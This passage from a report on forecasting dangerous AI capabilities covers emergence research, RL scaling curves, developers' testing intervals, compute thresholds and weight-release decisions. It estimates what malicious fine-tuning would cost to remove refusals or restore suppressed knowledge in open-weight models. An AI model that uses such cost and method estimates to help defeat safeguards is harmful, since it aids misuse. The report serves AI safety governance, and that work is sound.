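| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 20 billion |
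| Steps to the danger level | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 98 million | 33 million |
| Compute | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip-hours | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Cost of computing | $10 | $33 |
| Cost of computing and text | about $9,800 | about $3,300 |

F is three times as resistant as G in steps and tokens, but G is more than three times as resistant in compute because it is larger and needs ten times as much arithmetic per token. F costs more to attack if the attacker has to pay for text. If the text is free, G costs more, at $33 against $10 for F, but neither amount would deter anyone.

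No single index is right for all purposes, so the choice should follow from the question.

| Question | Most suitable index |
|---|---|
| Which defence lasts longest on the same model under the same attack? | Steps, with batch size and learning rate fixed |
| Could an attacker collect enough text? | Distinct tokens, with their source |
| How do models of different sizes compare? | Compute |
| What would an attack cost? | Chip-hours and working hours, including failed runs |
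| How long will released weights stay below the danger level? | Calendar time, with repeated attacks |
| Has a new model outgrown the tests on the last one? | Effective compute, based on general loss |

A report should use at least two indexes that measure different things, because a safeguard can multiply the amount of one resource an attacker needs while leaving another almost unchanged. Steps and tokens rise together when the batch size is fixed, so reporting both adds little. Distinct tokens and chip-hours are a better pair for an open-weight model, since distinct tokens measure how much text an attacker must find and chip-hours measure how much machine time they must pay for. If the report also gives the model size, batch size, sequence length, learning rate and type of chip, readers can work out most of the other indexes. They can't work out the hours that people spent on the attack,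 so testers should record those as they go.

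## Can the arrival of a capability be predicted before it happens?

A developer halfway through a training run has seen only the early part of the learning curve. Suppose the model has so far scored close to zero on a dangerous task. It is probably still far from the danger level if capabilities grow gradually, but its low score is poor evidence of how it will score next week if capabilities can arrive within a few hundred steps.

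### Emergence and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described dozens of abilities that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters almost never solved simple arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. Even the largest GPT-3 model could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which misled its developers into suspecting the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance on this task with the same general design and about eight times as much compute. These comparisons involve finished models of different sizes, but the same pattern could occur within a single training run.

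Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps came from two scores that give no partial credit. One requires the model's answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct choice.

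For example, if each step of a ten-step task succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. At p = 0.50, a developer who ran 100 trials would probably see no successes, even though the model could already do half of the steps. Extrapolating whole-task success in a straight line would also be misleading. Suppose p starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 with each doubling of compute. The first doubling adds nine points to whole-task success, so a straight line would predict 38% after three doublings, but the actual rate would be 60%.

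Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. With a larger test, even the small models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure.

A developer can get earlier warning by scoring each step of a task separately. For example, every model scored 0% without help in the simulated networks that Wallace and colleagues used to test gpt-oss, so the number of stages each model completed would have been more informative. The whole-task score still matters for judging danger, because an attacker usually needs the whole task to work.

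Averaging success rates across a task's steps can hide a step that the model usually fails. If nine steps succeed with probability 0.95 and the tenth with probability 0.05, the average is 0.86, but the whole task succeeds only 3% of the time. If the model then learns the tenth step as well as the others, whole-task success rises to 60%. Whether this can happen suddenly depends on how models learn individual skills.

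### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, and more recent experiments support them on this point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers kept checkpoints (saved copies) throughout training. The experiments used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting weights.

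Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, and the others learned at very different times. Larger models learned earlier on average, and every run with 160 million parameters or more succeeded. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct answer stayed very small and then jumped between two checkpoints. Later checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so even a developer tracking this continuous score would have had almost no warning.

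The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. But these skills are simple, and each test used a single prompt. A dangerous capability probably combines many skills, and the model's overall score could rise gradually if it learns them at different times.

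Chance can also make gradual progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes the results formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failures. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. If that share goes from 20% to 40% to 60% as models grow, and someone trains one model of each size, the most likely outcome is two failures followed by a success.

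The same split appeared under continued training. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, replaced parts of its final layers with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and ran each mixture 80 times. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. The models' prediction error at the 10% mixture also formed clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. But the jump from zero to 25% mainly shows that a model has learned to answer in the required format, not that it has acquired new knowledge.

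A developer planning one large run needs to forecast the probability that the model will gain the capability, as well as its score if it does. Smaller runs with several seeds can help with this forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, reports that capabilities generally appear at similar stages in different runs, but some runs differ substantially.

### Looking for precursors inside the model

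If a skill depends on an internal component that forms earlier, a developer might get advance warning of the skill by monitoring that component instead of the model's test score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with very small models learning induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Models develop a component that attends to the previous token before they become capable of induction.

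In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The formation of the component predicted when induction would appear, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. The slight early improvement on the task itself did not help predict the timing. The range was already narrow enough that always guessing its midpoint would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's forecast intervals were much narrower, at about 300 steps, and contained the actual step in all 15 runs held back for testing.

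Howe then trained models on an artificial language in which the component was useful for something other than induction. The component's appearance gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. Combining this sign with early improvement on the task removed the false alarms. The study is a preprint by one author, but it includes runs in which the capability never arrives, which is a good test of any warning sign. To apply the method to a dangerous capability, a developer would first have to identify that capability's precursor, which is much harder for virology troubleshooting than for pattern completion.

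### Fine-tuning weaker models to forecast stronger ones

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate when a model will manage a task without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the task makes the capability emerge in weaker models, and more data makes it emerge in weaker models still. Snell and colleagues measure this shift and extrapolate back to no fine-tuning. Their method does not require knowing how the capability works inside the model.

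They rank models by pretraining loss, the error in predicting ordinary text, which falls as models improve. They describe the score on a task as flat until the loss drops to a value E, after which it rises in a straight line:

score = a × max(E − loss, 0) + b

Here b is the score before emergence and a is the slope afterwards. To forecast E, they take checkpoints from a model that still performs at about chance level and fine-tune copies on different amounts of task data. Each amount, D, gives a different point of emergence, and they fit a curve to these points:

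E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

They then extend the curve down to the few examples a user would put in a prompt. The value of E at that point is their forecast for a model with no fine-tuning on the task.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using OpenLLaMA checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. All four main forecasts fell within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true point of emergence. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to find out how early the method could work.

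| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from weaker checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one failure came between two successes, although it was only just outside the limit. Four correct forecasts are also a small sample, since a method that works on half of all tasks would get all four right about 6% of the time.

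They also tried APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that emergence would occur at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size. The forecast was only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching that point would take a model more than four times as large. An error of 0.1 nats, which would count as a success in the main experiments, could therefore change the estimated size by a factor of two or more.

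This method suits a developer in mid-training, who can apply it to checkpoints from the current run. But the developer needs suitable training data for the dangerous task or a harmless substitute. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change in the model or brings out an existing ability.

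### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

When a capability has begun to improve, a developer can fit a curve to the run itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning on mathematics, using an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after compute C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the final score. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula therefore separates how good the model will become from how efficiently it gets there.

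In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding an unsettled early period of about 1,500, and forecast a final level of 0.645. The run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, gave a final level of 1.0 from the same data, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem.

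The forecast covered a doubling of compute but only a small part of the model's improvement. With the fitted values of about 10,900 chip-hours for C_mid and 1.70 for B, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 chip-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a rise of at most three percentage points, and Khatri and colleagues put the error in their estimates of A at about two points. Their forecasts for a smaller run and a much larger model also began when about 90% of the gain was complete. A developer worried about a dangerous capability would want a forecast much earlier.

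Early forecasts are harder because the scores have not yet visibly levelled off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study, compared the sigmoid with a simpler rule in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The simpler rule has no final level, so it can predict that the model will reach the danger level when the sigmoid predicts that it never will, even if both fit all the training so far.

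Khatri and colleagues also found that changing the training method can change the final level. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final level from 0.61 to 0.645. Some methods became unstable and stopped following the fitted curve. A developer who changes the training method partway through therefore has to make a new forecast.

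The forecasts were also of scores on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the collection the model trained on. Scores on outside tests tended to rise too, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the gains carry over. A developer training a model on mathematics could forecast its mathematics score accurately and still miss a change in its virology ability.

### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

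A model may already solve a problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning may only make it succeed more often. If so, giving the current model many attempts could show which problems it will later solve on the first attempt. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

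Results on mathematics largely support this idea. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. On two mathematics tests, only 0–1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not the original when each had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. One of the tests was AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training enabled a small model to solve 29 school mathematics problems it had previously got wrong, but the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

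But in the same study, when training restarted from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408.

Evidence from agents, which use tools or take many actions, suggests the opposite. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew, across several training algorithms and model designs. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar result for search agents, which also began to solve problems they had previously failed.

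Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and training raises the success rate on each step from 50% to 90%. The original model completes the whole task 0.1% of the time, so it has only a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The trained model completes it 35% of the time. A tester would probably conclude that training had added a capability, although the original model could already do each step half the time.

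*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with unlimited attempts. By this definition, the ten-step example is only a gain in reliability. No finite test can fully apply the definition. The distinction between a new capability and a gain in reliability also matters little to an attacker who can make only a few attempts.

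The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it is applied. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered the score with 32 attempts. It raised both when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. Models in that study with a higher pass@k before training generally scored higher afterwards. A developer can therefore use repeated attempts as an early warning, but failure in 64 or even 1,024 attempts does not rule out a capability emerging later, especially on long tasks.

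### When extrapolating a danger curve is justified

Most of these experiments concern mathematics, general knowledge or simple patterns. Some forecasts that deal more directly with dangerous behaviour are based on something other than the amount of training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses models' release dates to forecast scores on tests of hacking, AI research and software development. On the software test, it forecasts that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents will reach 87%, but simple agents that draw out less of a model's ability will reach only 54%. A forecast of dangerous capabilities therefore needs to state how hard testers will try to draw out the model's ability, as well as how much training the model will have had.

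Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how often a finished model will produce rare outputs, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, as the number of queries grows by up to a thousandfold. Their method is useful for a model that millions of people use, but it cannot predict how further training would change that model. Forecasts of rare outputs can also be far too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a forecast based on 44 prompts underestimated the risk for all eleven pretrained models at one or more scales of use, by a factor of up to 246.

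To justify extrapolating a dangerous capability's growth curve, a developer would need a record of forecasts for earlier models and comparable capabilities, made before the results were known. Those forecasts should start equally early on the curve, cover at least as large an increase in training as the new forecast, and include runs where the capability never arrived. Even if ten out of ten forecasts were correct, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

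To forecast a capability, a developer needs a trend in the current run to extrapolate. The forecast would be strongest if the score gives partial credit, has clearly begun to rise, and follows a similar path across several smaller runs with different seeds. The training method should stay the same over the forecast period. If one plausible curve crosses the danger level at twice the current compute and another never crosses it, the developer cannot use the second to rule out danger.

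While a score is still at zero, the developer has no curve to extrapolate. Scoring the steps separately, allowing many attempts and fine-tuning a checkpoint may each reveal an ability that the main test misses. If none of them does, the capability is less likely to be close, but the developer still can't predict when it will arrive and will have to keep testing as training continues.

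## From a measured curve to a risk decision

A developer that tests a model during training has to decide how much training to allow between tests, which depends on how fast the score could rise over the coming weeks or months. Later it has to decide whether to release the model's weights or let customers fine-tune it, and that depends on what outsiders could eventually train the model to do.

### Leaving a safety margin

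The next test has to come before the score can reach the danger level, with something to spare. The testers may have missed part of what the model can already do. Other people may find better ways of drawing its abilities out, through prompts, tools or a little fine-tuning, which researchers call elicitation. A full set of tests also takes time, and training may continue meanwhile. The safety margin is the gap between the measured score and the danger level, and it has to cover all of this:

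safety margin ≥ growth before the next test + growth during that test + gains from better elicitation + measurement error

The last two terms can shorten the wait a lot. After 800 steps, the invented model B scores about 0.58, and it will cross a danger level of 0.70 at step 1,609. A developer that knew the curve and fully trusted its test could wait 809 steps. Suppose that better elicitation might add 0.05 to the score and that sampling error might hide another 0.04. The developer then has to treat 0.61 as the limit, which B reaches at step 968. If the tests take as long as 100 steps of training, they have to start by step 868, only 68 steps away. The allowance shortens the wait so much because B is now gaining just 0.01 to 0.02 per 100 steps.

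A real developer doesn't know the curve, so it would have to use the fastest growth that fits its measurements. Before the score starts to rise, there is no growth to measure. AI companies have therefore set their testing intervals by general rules, measured in compute or months.

### Anthropic's intervals from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still six times short of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a test gave the warning and the required security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

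These numbers leave less room for error than they seem to. A model that just misses the warning level at one test can grow fourfold before the next, leaving only a factor of 1.5 of the buffer. That remainder has to cover further training during the tests and any ability the testers missed. Improvements after pretraining could be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, which is within the range that Heim and Koessler cite. If so, testers who achieved only a fivefold improvement would have missed a factor of two, which is more than the remaining 1.5.

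The 2023 policy also set how much further training to allow for. A model counted as dangerous if it already had the capability or could gain it through post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic thought that anyone could almost certainly remove a model's refusals within that budget, so refusals didn't affect the classification. The policy thus took the view that the highest reachable level matters, but limited the spending allowed to reach it. Because the limit is a percentage, it may not match any real attacker's budget. For gpt-oss, 1% of the estimated $4.2 million training cost would be $42,000, far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for an attacker. The fine-tuning that restored biology knowledge to Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model used about 5% as much text as pretraining, so a 1% limit would have excluded it.

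After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) records that the latest tests finished three days late and that some left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason before answering. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

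The second version, in October 2024, extended the three months to six, dropped the sixfold buffer, and replaced the 1% budget with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold increase and worded the other trigger as "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". It counted calendar months because Anthropic had no better measure of these improvements. A model below both triggers needed no further testing.

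The 2025 policy had two sensible provisions for models close to the danger threshold. If tests put a model just below the threshold, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer could limit further training to less than the fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

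Anthropic's testing schedule could miss gains from reinforcement learning. The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so later gains would fall mainly under the six-month rule. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their eight-billion-parameter mathematics model suggests that such gains can arrive well within six months. On that curve, the model made 53% of its eventual gain between 5,450 and 21,800 chip-hours, a fourfold increase. A developer with 1,000 chips running at the same efficiency would cover that range in about 16 hours. Larger models take longer, but a whole run could still fit between two tests six months apart.

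The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026 and no longer contains the fourfold increase or the six months of fine-tuning.

| | 2023 | October 2024 to 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute before a new test | 4 times | 4 times | not fixed |
| Fine-tuning progress before a new test | 3 months | 6 months | not fixed |
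| Buffer below the danger level | 6 times | not fixed | not fixed |
| Published risk report | none | none | every 3–6 months |

The new Risk Reports cover the evidence on a model's capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. They are published on a schedule, but that schedule doesn't limit how much training may pass between tests, as a testing schedule would have to. The reports cover models that Anthropic has deployed, publicly or in some cases internally. A model that is still in training and not yet in use could therefore improve a great deal without the policy requiring a test, although Anthropic may test it anyway.

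Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the wording "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Between reports, it requires an analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For a model in internal use, it allows 30 days after Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. In version 3.0, risks from biological and chemical weapons could also bring an internal model into a report. The later wording leaves them out for internal models, although someone could steal such a model's weights before its release.

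In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the rewrite's added transparency and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. But it noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

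### Other companies and the EU code

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of 2023 called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. It also called for fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities before testing it. With Anthropic's sixfold buffer, testing at every doubling would leave a threefold margin instead of a 1.5-fold one. That would require more tests, because a developer scaling up a hundredfold would pass six doublings but only three fourfold increases.

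OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The risk processes in this document apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. That scope suits decisions about release better than decisions about when to test during training.

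Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, commits the company to testing its most powerful models "regularly to check whether their AI capabilities are approaching a CCL", or critical capability level. Each set of early warning tests has an alert threshold, and reaching it signals that a critical level may be near. This sets the margin in terms of the test score, which is easier to check than a multiple of effective compute. But "regularly" doesn't specify an interval, and an alert threshold protects only if the model can't go from below it to the critical level between two tests. In an April 2026 update to its September 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added what it calls Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

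The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that sign it should carry out "lighter-touch model evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle", according to the law firm Kennedys. They also have to reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

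A developer could tie a trigger point to a date, an amount of compute, or a change in who can use the model, but for a learning curve the most useful trigger would be a score. For example, a developer could run a quick multiple-choice test every few hundred steps and carry out the full set of tests once accuracy rose by five points. The quick test would have to measure a skill that improves before the dangerous one does, or at least at the same time. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for staged tests, in which the result of a simple test determines whether a harder one is necessary.

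### Testing intervals and the UK cyber trend

Whether six months is a short or a long interval depends on how fast capabilities are growing. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this growth with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

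If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of 2^(m/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |

The last column adds the month or so that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for testing. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete two-hour tasks, and the best current model can complete one-hour tasks. On the slower trend, a six-month interval is just short enough, because the next model would reach 1.7 hours. On the faster trend, the next model would reach 2.4 hours, and the developer would discover the danger only after the model had passed the threshold. A developer that had based its interval on the November estimate would have had to shorten it in February.

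Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then went well beyond both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure how far beyond the trends they were, because its longest task would take an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The suite had no tasks hard enough to find the model's limit, much as a censored run stops before the result is known. A developer in this position needs harder tests before it can calculate a margin.

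Even the earlier estimates were rough. Leaving out any single model changed the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0, which means growth of 2.8 to 2.3 times over six months. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new results comparable, which understates what the models can do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that even more would probably help. An attacker who can afford longer attempts would therefore exceed the published horizon, and the safety margin has to cover that difference too.

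The trend compares the best models available at different dates. New pretraining runs, better reinforcement learning and better tools all contributed to it, so it cannot predict how fast a particular model will improve within a single training run. AISI warns that the fitted curve is not a prediction. However, AISI did find that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview gave stronger cyber results than the version it had first tested. The later checkpoint solved a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but the result shows why a test of one checkpoint should not replace a test of the next.

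### Thresholds based on training compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so lawmakers can use compute to decide which models need close attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A compute threshold works reasonably well for sorting models at the start, but less well for detecting how further training changes them.

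Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. Fine-tuning that adds 1% brings the total to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Fine-tuning that adds 14%, the largest share that Heim and Koessler found for a general-purpose model, brings it to about 1.03 × 10²⁵. If the rule counts both stages, only the second model exceeds the threshold, even if its fine-tuning was all on poetry and the first model's was on virology.

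Malicious fine-tuning usually adds far too little compute to matter under such a rule. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/770,000 of the EU threshold. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined might not push gpt-oss over the threshold. At the per-chip speed of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining run, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and $5 million of further training at $2 per chip-hour would add about 3.6 × 10²⁴. The total would be more than double the original compute but still about a third below the threshold.

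Later training also makes it unclear who has to test the model. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes it, and a second adds 4 × 10²⁴, neither company has used 10²⁵ operations, but the model's total exceeds that. The first company may never learn of the second one's work. The second may lack the skill to run the tests, and it may not know exactly how much compute the first company used. A rule that counts total compute therefore works only if the original developer publishes how much it used.

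Using effective compute instead would catch some capability gains that take little raw compute, but the effective compute figure depends on the choice of test. Although no compute threshold can replace measuring the capability, regulators could keep raw compute as the first filter and add triggers for changes it misses, such as training on specialist biology or a sharp rise on an inexpensive test.

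### Making the case before a training run

Some researchers want developers to justify a risky step in advance with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, in which it includes training and fine-tuning, and counts publishing weights as deployment. A developer could therefore write one safety case before a reinforcement-learning run and another before a release.

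For the training run, the developer's central claim would be that no checkpoint can reach the danger level before the next test, even if a thief stole the weights and fine-tuned them. To support this claim, the developer would first have to measure the current checkpoint after serious elicitation, including fine-tuning on the dangerous task or a harmless substitute. A low score would not be enough if the model refused or had never practised the test format.

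The developer would then need an upper limit on how fast the score could rise as training continues. The best evidence would come from earlier runs with the same training method, tested at close intervals on the same skills. The limit would also have to cover skills that the run doesn't aim to improve. A developer training a model on software tasks, for example, would need to know how much that training usually improves hacking ability.

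Past runs can support only a weak claim on their own. If the score stayed below the predicted limit in each of 20 comparable runs, the chance of exceeding it in the next could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and no developer is likely to have that many large, comparable runs. The safety case would have to add other protections, such as frequent tests during the run, the authority to stop it, and secure storage for every checkpoint. Anthropic's 2023 policy was to lock down access immediately if a model exceeded the danger level during training, and then consider deleting the weights.

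A safety case for a training run would depend on forecasts of whether further training and elicitation would improve the test results. Anthropic's 2025 policy required such a forecast for the period before the next full assessment. But Anthropic treated this forecasting as an open research question, describing the forecasts as informal and saying that it hoped to make them reliable enough for judging risk.

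### Deciding whether to release the weights

For a release, the time between tests matters much less, because the developer can't act on a later result. The developer needs to combine the highest capability level training can reach, the cost of reaching it, the number of groups that could afford it, and what those groups could already do with other models.

If no affordable training takes the model to the danger level, the calculation ends there. If some training does, let c be the cheapest way of reaching that level with the new model, and c₀ the cheapest way with models that are already available. N(c) is again the number of hostile groups willing and able to spend at least c. When c is lower than c₀, the release adds

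additional capable groups = N(c) − N(c₀)

When c is higher than c₀, it adds none, since attackers would use the existing model.

Suppose the cheapest existing route costs $1 million, five groups could afford it, and the number of groups able to pay halves each time the cost doubles. Without protection, the new model can be made dangerous for $250,000. Twenty groups could afford that, so the release would add 15 groups. If filtering the training data raises the cost to $800,000, only about six groups could afford it, and the release would add about one.

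The calculation changes if anyone publishes an altered copy that others can use. Suppose each successful group has a 5% chance of doing so. With 20 groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. With six it is 26%, not much above the 23% for the five groups that could already succeed. Raising the cost therefore excludes some attackers and also makes publication less likely. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of N or the chance of publication. A developer should check whether its decision would change if these guesses were wrong by a factor of five.

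Whether to compare a model with existing ones is also a policy choice. In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against search engines and textbooks and left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its 2026 policy allows comparison with competitors under certain conditions. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument that it adds little to that risk, it has to describe what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, both have to approve the Risk Report. Developers of open models could use a similar rule, together with a limit on the absolute level of danger, since small increases can add up to a large one.

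### Offering fine-tuning without releasing the weights

A company that offers fine-tuning has more control, and it can use the learning curve to set a cap, which should be based on the fastest run its testers managed. If that run reached the danger level after 20 million tokens, a cap of 5 million tokens leaves a fourfold margin for customers with better data or settings. The cap has to apply to a customer's total fine-tuning of the same model. Otherwise the customer could keep fine-tuning the result and reach 20 million tokens in four rounds. Several accounts training on copies of one dataset are harder to detect, but their training doesn't accumulate in the same way unless someone can combine the trained models.

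Screening the data also matters, because harmless text can bring back suppressed knowledge. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for filtering customers' training data and automatically checking that fine-tuning had not weakened the model's safety training. The company could also run a small test of dangerous knowledge on each fine-tuned model before giving it to the customer, and withhold any model whose score had risen sharply.

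For more dangerous models, the same policy required experts to attack the model in every form the company offered and find no important route to catastrophic misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that passing this test might be difficult or impossible if it released the weights or offered fine-tuning without moderation. In the 2025 version, Anthropic repeated that warning and also told testers to allow for the chance that someone would use the company's fine-tuning service, or stolen weights, to take a model over the threshold in the following months. It conceded that estimating this was very difficult.

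### Three verdicts on one curve

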